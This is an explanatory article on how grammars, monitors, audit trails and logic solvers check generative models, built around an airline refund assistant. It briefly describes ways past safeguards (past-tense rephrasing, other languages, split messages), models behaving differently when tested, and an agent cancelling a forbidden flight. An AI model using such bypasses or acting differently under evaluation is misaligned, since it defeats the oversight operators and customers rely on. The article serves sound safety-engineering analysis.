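# Symbolic modules, audit trails and validators for generative models: what risk they remove and what they leave unverified

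## What can and cannot be checked in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code or instructions to other software by repeatedly drawing the next small piece from a probability distribution learned from data. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known examples. Companies that deploy them usually add grammars that restrict the output, logic programs that check it, rules that block certain actions, classifiers that screen text, logs, and sometimes outside auditors. These safeguards check different things, so a system can pass a strict check of one property while nobody has a way to check another.

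### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "Your flight has been", the token "cancelled" might get 0.41, "delayed" 0.33, and "eaten" something very close to zero. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, with each factor conditional on everything that came before:

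p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Operators can remove the randomness in token selection by always choosing the most likely token. This makes the output more repeatable but does not ensure that it is correct.

The same procedure lets a model act. A model with access to a booking system can produce a line of text in an agreed format, such as "cancel_ticket" followed by a ticket number, and ordinary software reads the line and carries it out. Researchers call a model that uses tools in this way an agent. Because the model only emits tokens and other software carries out the action, a safeguard can always be placed between the request and the action.

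The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over an enormous number of examples to bring the model's output closer to the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that models have billions or trillions of these weights and represent information in a highly distributed way, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A programmer can find the refund rule in the code of a conventional booking program and change it, but nobody can locate the rule in a language model that way.

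Operators write rules for the model in the prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. These rules are another input to the model's calculation, so they make forbidden outputs less likely, perhaps far less likely, but still possible.

### An airline assistant

An airline might use a generative model to build an assistant that can look up flights, cancel tickets and write to customers, but must not cancel and refund a flight already flown. This scenario follows one in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong, Ray and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents. Although the rule is easy to state, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) observed in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that an agent could cancel a flown flight when the rule was only in the prompt.

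Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 passengers a year ask for a refund on a flown flight, that the model wrongly produces the cancellation in one case out of 100, and that a ticket costs $400. The expected loss is 20,000 × 0.01 × $400, or $80,000 a year. If the airline adds a check that stops 95 per cent of the wrong cancellations, the residual risk, meaning the expected harm left after the safeguards have acted, is $4,000 a year. The airline could also reduce the severity, for example by capping automatic refunds at $100. The model would be wrong just as often, but each error would cost less.

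Neither measure requires anyone to understand the model. The calculation does require a figure for how often the model errs, and that figure is only as reliable as the method used to produce it. The calculation also covers only one kind of harm, since a check on cancellations does not limit the damage the assistant can do by writing letters.

### Verification and testing

Checking anything requires a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough for someone to judge whether a given case meets it. "Do not refund a flight already flown" is precise enough. Hong and colleagues found a instruction in one set of agent tests, "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", that is too vague because it leaves open what counts as unsafe.

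Verification establishes that something meets its specification, either in one case or in all cases. Verifying a single flight cancellation is easy because software can look up the flight's status in the database before issuing the refund. Verifying all cases means showing that no possible input leads to a forbidden output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different messages of 100 tokens, so trying them all is impossible and some kind of proof is needed. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a model satisfies certain safety conditions. According to Bengio and colleagues, these proofs assume that testing conditions match deployment conditions, and nobody can currently scale them to large models.

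In testing, the airline instead tries a sample of conversations, counts the failures and infers how the assistant will behave in the rest. This is useful, and most knowledge about language models comes from it, but the inference is weaker than it looks. If the assistant wrongly requests a cancellation in an average of one in every 1,000 relevant conversations, a tester who runs 1,000 independent trials still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

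That calculation also assumes that customers resemble the test cases, which may not be true in real use. Some customers will look for phrasing that gets past the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training, and they report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. They call the resulting mismatch between test results and behaviour in practice the "evaluation gap". They also conclude that if red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points, finds no risks, that does not show that the risks are low.

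### Five objects of checking

Suppose a passenger writes to the airline on 9 May to ask for a refund on her 3 May ticket from Madrid to Boston. She says she was ill. The database lists the flight as flown. The model generates a request to cancel the ticket, the software blocks it and returns an error, and the model then generates a letter to the passenger. Much of this might be worth checking.

A short program can fully check the *form* of the request, such as whether it names a tool that exists and whether the ticket number has the right number of characters. The forbidden cancellation would still pass this check, because a request to refund a flown flight can be well formed.

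Whether the step is permitted is a question about *action*. The blocking software checks the requested cancellation against the flight's status and stops it. Software that observes each action of a running system and can stop it is called a monitor. A monitor is sound if it lets through nothing that its rule forbids. Soundness is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocked every cancellation would be sound but useless. An exact monitor blocks everything forbidden and nothing permitted, but it is exact only relative to its rule and its data. For example, if a passenger never boarded, somebody at the airline has to decide whether "flown" refers to the aircraft or to her, and the monitor will apply that decision even if it is a poor one.

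Suppose the letter tells the passenger that the airline cannot refund her ticket but will send a voucher for the full fare under its medical policy, when the airline has no medical policy. This is a failure of *content*, which concerns whether an output is true or harmless. No monitor on the cancellation tool will catch it. Software can check some statements against the database, such as a departure time, but a letter can contain any number of claims and promises that correspond to no field in it. The policy in *τ²-Bench* forbids the agent to give any information that did not come from the user or the tools, and Hong and colleagues count this among the requirements that fixed rules cannot enforce. They also cite the case of Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

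*General behaviour* means whether the model will comply on every input. The blocked request of 9 May is, if anything, evidence that it will not, since the model did produce the request. A correct refusal would not have settled the question either, because the next passenger may write in Swahili or spread the request over several harmless-looking messages. Bengio and colleagues describe people getting past language models' safeguards in both ways.

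The last item is *process*, meaning how the model reached its output. The model may have requested the cancellation because it miscalculated the dates, because the passenger's account of her illness outweighed the rule in the prompt, or because the training data contained thousands of sympathetic replies in which somebody grants a refund. The monitor would return the same error message in each case. Its refusal proves that the system complied this once, but doesn't show why the model made the request.

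Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also output, generated token by token like the answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that monitoring it can be an unreliable way to tell what the model is doing.

A model can also take the right action through a bad process. For example, it might turn down the passenger's claim because she wrote in Spanish. If she has already taken the flight, the refusal is correct and passes every check on actions. The fault shows only when another Spanish speaker, with a valid claim, is also refused.

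If the monitor is sound, the database is correct and there is no other route to the refund system, then the airline has verified that no message will make the system refund a flown flight. This guarantee applies to the model and the monitor together, under one rule. The model is still as likely as before to issue a request for the forbidden refund, and the airline still relies on the model for anything that no monitor covers, such as the letters.

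### Opacity and unverifiability

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called this difficulty about process epistemic opacity. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, paraphrases it as the responsible person's inability to survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known output. Opacity in this sense depends on who the person is and how much time they have, so a process that a research team could reconstruct in six months is still opaque to a refund clerk who has customers waiting.

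Unverifiability differs from opacity. A property is unverifiable when no available method can establish it, so calling a model "unverifiable" says very little unless the property is named. For example, the form of a tool call can be verified even though the model that produced it is opaque. A property of a transparent procedure can also be unverifiable. One such procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. A child can follow each step, but mathematicians have spent decades without finding a proof that the procedure always reaches 1.

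The claim that safeguards limit harm without making the model verifiable has two compatible parts that need different evidence. The first is that safeguards can reduce harm. The airline can test this by comparing how many forbidden cancellations went through before and after it installed the monitor. Safeguards may fail to reduce harm in a particular case, for example if staff stop reading the letters because they trust the new filter. (Bengio and colleagues describe this tendency, automation bias, as a known weakness of human oversight.) The second part is that safeguards leave the model's general behaviour and its process unverified. No such comparison could establish or refute this, because it depends on whether any method exists that would establish how the model behaves on every input, or how it came to a given output.

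### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can also try to make the model itself safer by choosing its training data and training it further, which changes the probabilities of its outputs. The other safeguards act outside the model, at different points between the customer's message and its effect in the world.

| Safeguard | Position | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Before the model, on the customer's message | Content of the request |
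| Grammar or schema | At the drawing of each token, or on the finished output | Form |
| Logic solver | After the model, before release | Content, where somebody can express it in logic |
| Output classifier or model judge | After the model, before release | Content, by estimate |
| Access rule or monitor | Between the tool request and the booking system | Action |
| Audit trail | Alongside the system | Nothing at the time; it keeps material for later checks |
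| Outside auditor | Outside the company, before or after deployment | Whatever the records and the auditor's access allow |

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, describes input and output classifiers placed on either side of the model. Most such classifiers are themselves learned models, so an airline that uses one to screen its outgoing letters is usually checking one opaque component with another. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), symbolic checkers, which work by explicit rules or logic, generally give hard guarantees on a narrow range of tasks, while learned checkers cover many more tasks but are less reliable.

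The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, lists a model's internal computations among the things developers can monitor, along with hardware, prompts and outputs. Monitoring these computations comes closer than any other safeguard to checking how a model produces its output, but Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods for it lack robustness and reliability.

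The audit trail is a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, actions, versions and approvals. It does not prevent any action by itself, but the airline could use it to show that on 9 May the model requested a cancellation and the monitor blocked it. The trail is also incomplete as evidence of what happened. In *CrossAudit* (2026), a design for auditing scientific work by AI agents, the ledger proves that an exchange took place but not which model answered.

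## Restricting outputs to a grammar or schema

Form is the easiest of the five objects to check. Software can also stop a generative model from producing malformed output, a technique researchers call constrained decoding. Operators use it mainly where other software reads the output, since a booking system, for example, cannot carry out a cancellation request with a missing bracket.

The operator starts with a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings of characters are well formed. Most tools now accept a grammar written in JSON Schema, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report in *JSONSchemaBench*, a comparison of such tools. JSON is a text format that stores data in named fields, and a schema lists the fields and the values each may hold. The airline's schema might require a tool name from a fixed list and a ticket number of exactly six digits, as in:

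{"tool": "cancel_ticket", "ticket": "407122"}

### How the mask works

A program called a grammar engine compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states, each with a list of the characters that may come next. After four digits of the ticket number, for example, only another digit may follow. If the schema allows fields to be nested to any depth, the automaton also needs memory to track which brackets are still open.

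The engine then runs alongside the model. At each step the model computes a probability for every token as usual, and the engine lists the legal ones. A token is legal if at least one well-formed output begins with the text so far plus that token. The token that ends the output is legal only when the text is already complete. The engine sets the probability of every illegal token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

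p′(t) = p(t) · 1[t legal] / (sum of p over all legal tokens)

The term 1[t legal] equals one for a legal token and zero for any other. Suppose that after "40712" the model gives "2" a probability of 0.50, "7" 0.20, a space 0.25 and "x" 0.05. Only the two digits are legal, and dividing by their total of 0.70 raises "2" to 0.71 and "7" to 0.29. The program draws one of them, moves the automaton to its next state, and repeats these steps for the next token.

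Most of the engineering difficulty arises because a model's tokens do not match the units of the grammar. A single token may contain both a digit and the closing quotation mark, which makes it legal after five digits but not after four. The engine has to determine which tokens are legal across the whole vocabulary. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report that earlier engines took tens of minutes to prepare common grammars, and that their own method was 17.71 times faster.

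### The guarantee and its exceptions

Masking guarantees that every completed output is well formed. It allows only tokens that leave at least one well-formed completion, and it lets the model stop only where the text is already well formed. This holds for every possible prompt, including hostile ones, and would hold even for an untrained model. Testing could not establish such a guarantee. Masking can provide it because a program can always decide whether a string fits a grammar of this kind.

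The guarantee covers only completed outputs, and operators limit output length. If an output reaches the limit in the middle of a ticket number, the result is a fragment that no JSON parser will accept. A model can also fail to finish because it keeps repeating tokens that the mask allows. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes such endless repetition, including under JSON schemas, and more often with smaller models.

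Validity rates in practice therefore fall short of 100 per cent. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent across six models and four formats. The tests limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, so truncation may account for some of the remaining failures.

The guarantee also depends on the engine enforcing the whole schema. JSON Schema has dozens of features, such as minimum list lengths and conditional fields, and engines support different subsets of them. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and ran six engines on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the resulting output was valid.

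| Engine | Function-call schemas covered | GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields covered | Valid outputs among the large schemas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine ran with a different model, so its coverage is not directly comparable with the others. It followed a distinct policy, rejecting about nine in ten of the large schemas and producing valid output for all those it accepted. An operator who gets an error message at least knows there is no guarantee. Outlines scored low largely because the researchers stopped any run that took more than 40 seconds to compile or to generate. These results date from January 2025, and the ranking may have changed since.

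An engine that ignores a rule without reporting it is more dangerous than one that reports it. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 test categories. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. An ordinary validator can catch these errors by checking the finished output against the schema, which takes little computation.

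*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that different libraries may produce different outputs from the same schema because JSON Schema does not define where spaces and line breaks may go. This may happen even when both libraries enforce the schema correctly.

Speed also varies by engine. On the function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without a mask and about 30 with Llamacpp or Outlines. Outlines needed another 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, less than the model alone, because it doesn't run the model for text that the schema fully determines, such as the characters between the tool name and the ticket number.

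### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking changes the relative probabilities of the legal outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passenger wants to give up a ticket and the schema allows two values in a field: "cancel_without_refund" and "escalate", which passes the case to an employee. The model gives the token "cancel" a probability of 0.9 and "escalate" 0.1. After "cancel", it would continue with "_with_refund" 99% of the time, which the schema forbids, and with "_without_refund" 1% of the time. "Escalate" needs no further tokens. Without masking, the model would therefore produce "escalate" with probability 0.1 and "cancel_without_refund" with probability 0.009. Masking each token forces "_without_refund" after "cancel", which raises the probability of "cancel_without_refund" to 0.9 and leaves "escalate" at 0.1.

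Without the mask, the model would produce "cancel_without_refund" with probability 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and "escalate" with probability 0.1. The cancellation would therefore make up 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8 per cent, of its legal outputs. With the mask, the program still draws "cancel" 90 per cent of the time, because both first tokens are legal. The engine then removes "_with_refund", which leaves only "_without_refund". As a result, nine passengers in ten lose their ticket without a refund, although the unmasked model would have produced that output less than 1 per cent of the time.

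Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave this problem its standard form. To match the model's own distribution over legal outputs, the program should draw each token in proportion to

p(t) · c(t)

where c(t) is the probability that the model, writing freely after t, would end up with a legal output. They call it expected future grammaticality. In the example it is 0.01 for "cancel" and 1 for "escalate". Masking in effect treats every value of c above zero as if it were 1. The exact value is out of reach in general, because computing it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

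They also showed the effect on a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it complied about 90 per cent of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1, compliance fell to 30 per cent, because whenever the model started with 0, the grammar allowed only zeros after it.

### Corrections

Rejection sampling, which is older than masking, is one exact remedy. The model generates text without constraints, and the system discards malformed outputs and keeps the first legal one. This takes about nine attempts on average in the refund example, but it may take millions with a strict grammar and a long output.

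Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, an algorithm that learns from its own samples. It starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removed along each path, and lowers its estimate of c for that path. After one draw of "cancel_without_refund", it would have the right value for "cancel" and would then draw that token about 8 per cent of the time. Real grammars have far more paths than this example. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

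Later methods try to make the same correction with less computation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exactness of rejection sampling but avoids beginnings already found to lead to no valid output. Lipkin and LeBrun (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, check far fewer tokens against the constraint and weight the samples to compensate for the distortion. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some distortion in return for speed.

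In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a very small second model before deployment to predict c from the automaton's state and the candidate token. Its training data are 1,000 outputs that the main model wrote without a mask, each labelled as legal or not. The engine then multiplies each legal token's probability by the predicted c. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A simple version of the method took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp.

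The comparison somewhat disadvantages ASAp, which the researchers capped at 100 samples per grammar because of the computation it requires. On one of four database-query tasks, plain masking rather than their own method stayed closest to the target. The prediction is only an estimate of c, but the output remains well formed however inaccurate the estimate is, because the mask still applies.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to work under the grammar. On two benchmark tasks, the trained model scored higher in a single pass than methods that generate ten samples and reweight or choose among them.

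The sampling corrections recover the model's own distribution over outputs that satisfy the grammar or schema. If the model was already likely to pick a wrong value, even a perfect correction leaves that error likely.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

Studies disagree on how masking affects accuracy. Geng and colleagues found a small benefit when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on three reasoning tasks, with one JSON field for the reasoning and another for the answer. On school arithmetic, accuracy was 80.1 per cent without a mask and between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent with one, depending on the engine that applied it. On the other two tasks, the gain ranged from zero to 3.3 percentage points.

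Lee and colleagues found that structured output reduced accuracy, and traced most of the loss to the prompt. Their six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 61.5 per cent of mathematics, science and logic questions correctly in free text. When the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or LaTeX, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. Adding the mask lowered it to 55.7 per cent. If that is right, better sampling can recover only a small part of the loss, because most of it happens before the engine masks anything.

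These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies scored answers differently. Geng and colleagues compared outputs with and without a mask and required an exact match with the right answer, which can penalise an unmasked model for a correct answer in the wrong format. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even when the output was malformed. The first study therefore partly measures whether software can read the answer, while the second measures whether the answer is correct, and an operator needs both.

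The loss also varies widely by model. Three newer commercial models in the study by Lee and colleagues lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, fell from 88.9 to 29.5 per cent on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which are valid XML but don't answer the question. The researchers suspect that its training on structured output had concentrated on JSON.

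Model size does not reliably predict whether a required format will do harm. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) concludes that the same format can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones, though it also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found almost the reverse pattern. Masking helped some weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of the very large Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent. An operator would do better to test the exact combination of model, schema and engine than to rely on an average from any of these studies.

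A fairly dependable remedy is to let the model answer in free text first and put the answer into the required format in a second pass. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, while using roughly twice as many tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this helps because the distortion at each step depends on how much probability the legal tokens had before masking, which a draft in the prompt can raise.

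Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to tool calls and program code, where an output's correctness depends partly on following the grammar.

### Types in program code

Rules on the form of program code can cover types as well as syntax. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) examined model-written TypeScript programs that failed to compile. They found that 6 per cent of the errors were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and 94 per cent were type errors, in which a program uses a value of the wrong kind, such as a number where a function requires text.

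An ordinary grammar cannot check whether a name is legal at a given point in a program, because that depends on how the program declared it many lines earlier. Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that records every declared name and its type. In one of their examples, the program has stored a number as "num" and is about to pass it to parseInt, which accepts only text. Without the mask, CodeLlama 34B passed the number directly, and the program did not compile. Their engine searches for chains of operations that turn a number into text, such as ".toString()", and masks every continuation that cannot produce text. With the mask, the same model completed the line correctly.

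Across two sets of programming tasks, the method cut compilation errors by more than half when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The share of programs that did what the task required rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in relative terms. The parseInt example helps to explain the gap. The search also admits "num.isFinite().toString()", which compiles because the types fit, but produces a meaningless result because it passes the text "true" or "false" to a function meant to read a number.

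### A well-formed request for the wrong ticket

The airline has the same problem. Suppose a passenger holds ticket 407122 to Boston in June and ticket 407172 to Lisbon in July, and asks the assistant to cancel the Lisbon ticket. If the model generates a request to cancel 407122, the Boston ticket, every token is legal. The monitor that checks for flown flights would also let the request through, since neither flight has left.

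For each conversation, the operator can build a schema that lists only this passenger's tickets. This rules out invented ticket numbers and other people's bookings. The schema still allows both her Boston and Lisbon tickets, however, and the choice between them depends on what she wrote, which the schema does not contain.

A strict schema can hide the model's uncertainty. If a customer with two tickets writes only "please cancel my flight", an unconstrained model might ask which one she means. A schema that requires a ticket number rules out that question, so the model has to output one of the two numbers. The operator can avoid this by allowing a third value, such as "ask_customer", but the schema cannot ensure that the model chooses it when it should.

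## Translating answers into logic and checking them

A grammar or schema can't determine whether a letter telling a passenger she can have a refund agrees with the airline's refund policy. A logic program can, if the policy and the letter are both written as formulas. Writing the formulas used to take a trained logician, but language models now do it quickly and cheaply. Researchers call this translation from ordinary language into logic autoformalisation. It extends rule-based checking from the form of an output to part of its content.

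### From a policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how they built it. Before any customer writes, a language model goes through the policy document passage by passage and translates it into variables and rules. The notation is SMT-LIB, a standard logic language that puts the operator before the things it connects. The airline's rule on flown flights could become

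(=> flown (not refundable))

which means "if the flight has flown, the ticket is not refundable". Each variable carries a description in English, so that later translations use it in the same sense. Suppose the policy has one other rule, that passengers get a refund when the airline cancels their flight:

(=> cancelledByAirline refundable)

Staff can read these rules, try them out on test questions and correct them.

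Each time the assistant answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. A program called a solver then checks both against the rules.

| Answer | Premise | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your flight has flown, so we cannot refund it." | flown | not refundable | Follows from the rules |
| "Your flight has flown, but you can have a refund." | flown | refundable | Contradicts the rules |
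| "Your flight has not left, so you can have a refund." | not flown | refundable | Undetermined |

When the verdict is "undetermined", the solver supplies one case in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. In the last row, a refund is due if the airline cancelled the flight, but the rules do not promise one to a passenger who has merely changed her mind. The operator can pass both cases back to the assistant, which might then write "If we cancel your flight, you can have a refund", an answer that follows from the rules. An and colleagues tested such retries on policies from six businesses, and three rounds raised the share of answers the service approved from 9 to 46 per cent.

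Some text cannot be translated because the rules contain no variable for it, such as an apology or a hotel recommendation. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a similar check on a model's written reasoning steps. When the vocabulary is too small to express a step, the system tries up to three times to add new terms before it marks the step as untranslatable.

The solver takes its premises from the conversation without checking whether they are true. If a passenger claims that the airline cancelled her flight and the assistant replies that she is owed a refund, the answer follows from her claim and the rules even if the flight left on time. The airline still has to look up the flight in its database.

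### What the solver does

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether a conclusion follows by searching for a case in which the rules, the premise and the negation of the conclusion are all true. For the first answer in the table, such a case would be a ticket that is both flown and refundable. The first rule excludes any such ticket, so no such case exists and the conclusion follows.

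A person could list all eight combinations of three true-or-false variables by hand. An and colleagues translated a 274-page document into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which leaves far too many combinations to list. A solver instead sets one variable to true or false, works out which other values the rules then force, and undoes earlier choices when it reaches a contradiction. It records which choices caused the contradiction so it never tries them together again.

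The "theories" cover things such as numbers. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can afford to enter a park, and a chatbot replies that she cannot. The solver found that she can if she first buys $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total to $35.34 with tax. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had accepted the chatbot's reply when asked to judge it. But no program can decide every question about whole numbers, and solvers sometimes return "unknown" or run out of time.

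### The weak point is the translation

Suppose the assistant writes, "We cannot refund a flown flight online, but our telephone staff can." If the translator keeps only the first half, the premise is "flown" and the conclusion is "not refundable". The solver then approves the whole reply, even though the second half promises a forbidden refund. The solver's proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the claim about telephone staff.

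An invented example shows how much translation errors matter. An assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The rules are correct and complete, and the solver makes no mistakes. The translator mistranslates 5 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers, and half of these mistranslations happen to be provable.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation, approved | 855 | 0 |
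| Unfaithful translation, approved | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Not approved | 22.5 | 97.5 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The solver approves 880 answers, of which 2.5, or about 0.3 per cent, are wrong. Without the check, 10 per cent would have been wrong. The check also holds back 22.5 correct answers.

In practice an operator knows none of these figures at the start. The share of wrong answers can be estimated by judging a sample. Estimating the translation error rate means comparing formulas with the original sentences, which takes longer and needs someone who reads logic. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports such a comparison for 108 steps of proofs about computer programs. GPT-4.1 had translated 90 of them correctly, an error rate of 17 per cent. If that rate held for the airline, 1 per cent of the approved answers would be wrong instead of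 0.3 per cent.

The assumption that translation errors are equally likely for right and wrong answers is harder to defend. A phrase that misled the assistant may also mislead the translator, especially if both are similar language models. Suppose the translator mistranslates 30 of the 100 wrong answers and 24 of those become provable. Then 2.7 per cent of the approvals are wrong, even though the translator is as accurate as before on the correct answers. Retries may raise that percentage, because each rewritten answer is another chance for a bad translation to pass.

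An error in a rule does more damage than an error in one answer because it recurs in every conversation where the rule applies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the accuracy of the formal policy as the policy writer's separate responsibility, because the enforcing program cannot recover a condition the writer left out.

### Amazon's own measurements

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs based on 59 documents. About a third of the answers were wrong, mostly because the researchers had removed a condition, negated a claim or merged contradictory conditions. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions. No human had corrected the rules they used. Three language models translated each answer, and the service approved it only if all three translations agreed in meaning and the solver found that the answer followed from the rules.

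An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent, meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The service approved ten wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, or 0.6 per cent, so it was not sound in the strict sense, which allows no wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they report other figures beside it.

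| Checker | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 179 | 10 (5.6%) | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 344 | 27 (7.8%) | 28.0% |
| Three model judges agree, no solver | 396 | 30 (7.6%) | 32.4% |
| LINC, an earlier solver-based system | 76 | 1 (1.3%) | 6.6% |

The third column matters to a customer who reads an approved answer. About one approval in 18 was wrong. Simply asking three language models whether the answer was right did slightly worse, with one wrong approval in 13, but approved twice as many correct answers. A smaller share of LINC's approvals were wrong, but it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

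These rates depend on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If the service performed the same way on the airline's 1,000 answers, it would approve about 136, of which 1.3 per cent would be wrong. The other 864 would have to be retried or passed to an employee. An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a false approval is far worse than a false rejection in regulated industries, which may well be true of a bank's loan terms. They also say that their artificial errors may not resemble real ones, and they have not published their version of the test set.

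Correcting the rules by hand seems to help a good deal. An and colleagues had the service translate the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, then spent several hours correcting the result. On 62 test cases, the checker approved 13 answers with the uncorrected rules, two of them wrong. With the corrected rules, it approved 20 of the 44 correct answers and no wrong ones. The test was small, and people had already used some of the cases while making the corrections. A checker that gets one approval in ten wrong would still get 20 in a row right 12 per cent of the time.

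One correction dealt with an exception that the automatic translation had missed. The policy says early on that a passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, and much later that a passenger whom the airline denied boarding does get one. The translation turned both into rules without exceptions. When a test question described a passenger denied boarding, her situation contradicted the rules, and the service flagged the conflict. Another sentence in the policy says that a delay of at least five hours may entitle passengers to a refund, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to people who flew anyway. A solver could not settle that, so somebody had to decide what the airline meant, as with the word "flown".

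### Detecting unfaithful translations

A solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula matches an English sentence. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied translations that run without error and produce the expected verdict but differ in meaning from a reference translation. For example, if the policy grants refunds for delays of more than five hours and the translator writes "less than", the rules are still consistent, so a consistency check passes for both the correct and the incorrect version.

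Their main test set had 950 model-written translations, 260 of which had this fault. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rank a random faithful translation above a random unfaithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.500, because both kinds of translation produce the same verdict. A vote among five samples scored 0.863. Their own method, a 27-billion-parameter language model trained on examples labelled by a solver, scored 0.961. It reads the problem and the formula and judges, yes or no, whether the formula is faithful.

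That is a good result, but it reintroduces the dependence on a learned model that the logic was supposed to remove. The solver produced the training labels by comparing translations with a reference, which is not available when the system is in use. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) observes that the usual trade-off between symbolic and learned checkers also applies to translations.

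The method Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett describe in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* also needs no reference. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas statutes, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife. If the formulas are not equivalent, some step went wrong. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the translation is right, because a model that faithfully puts a wrong formula into English will get the same wrong formula back. This may explain why round-trip translation scored only 0.578 when Singh and colleagues tried it on a smaller set of 488 translations.

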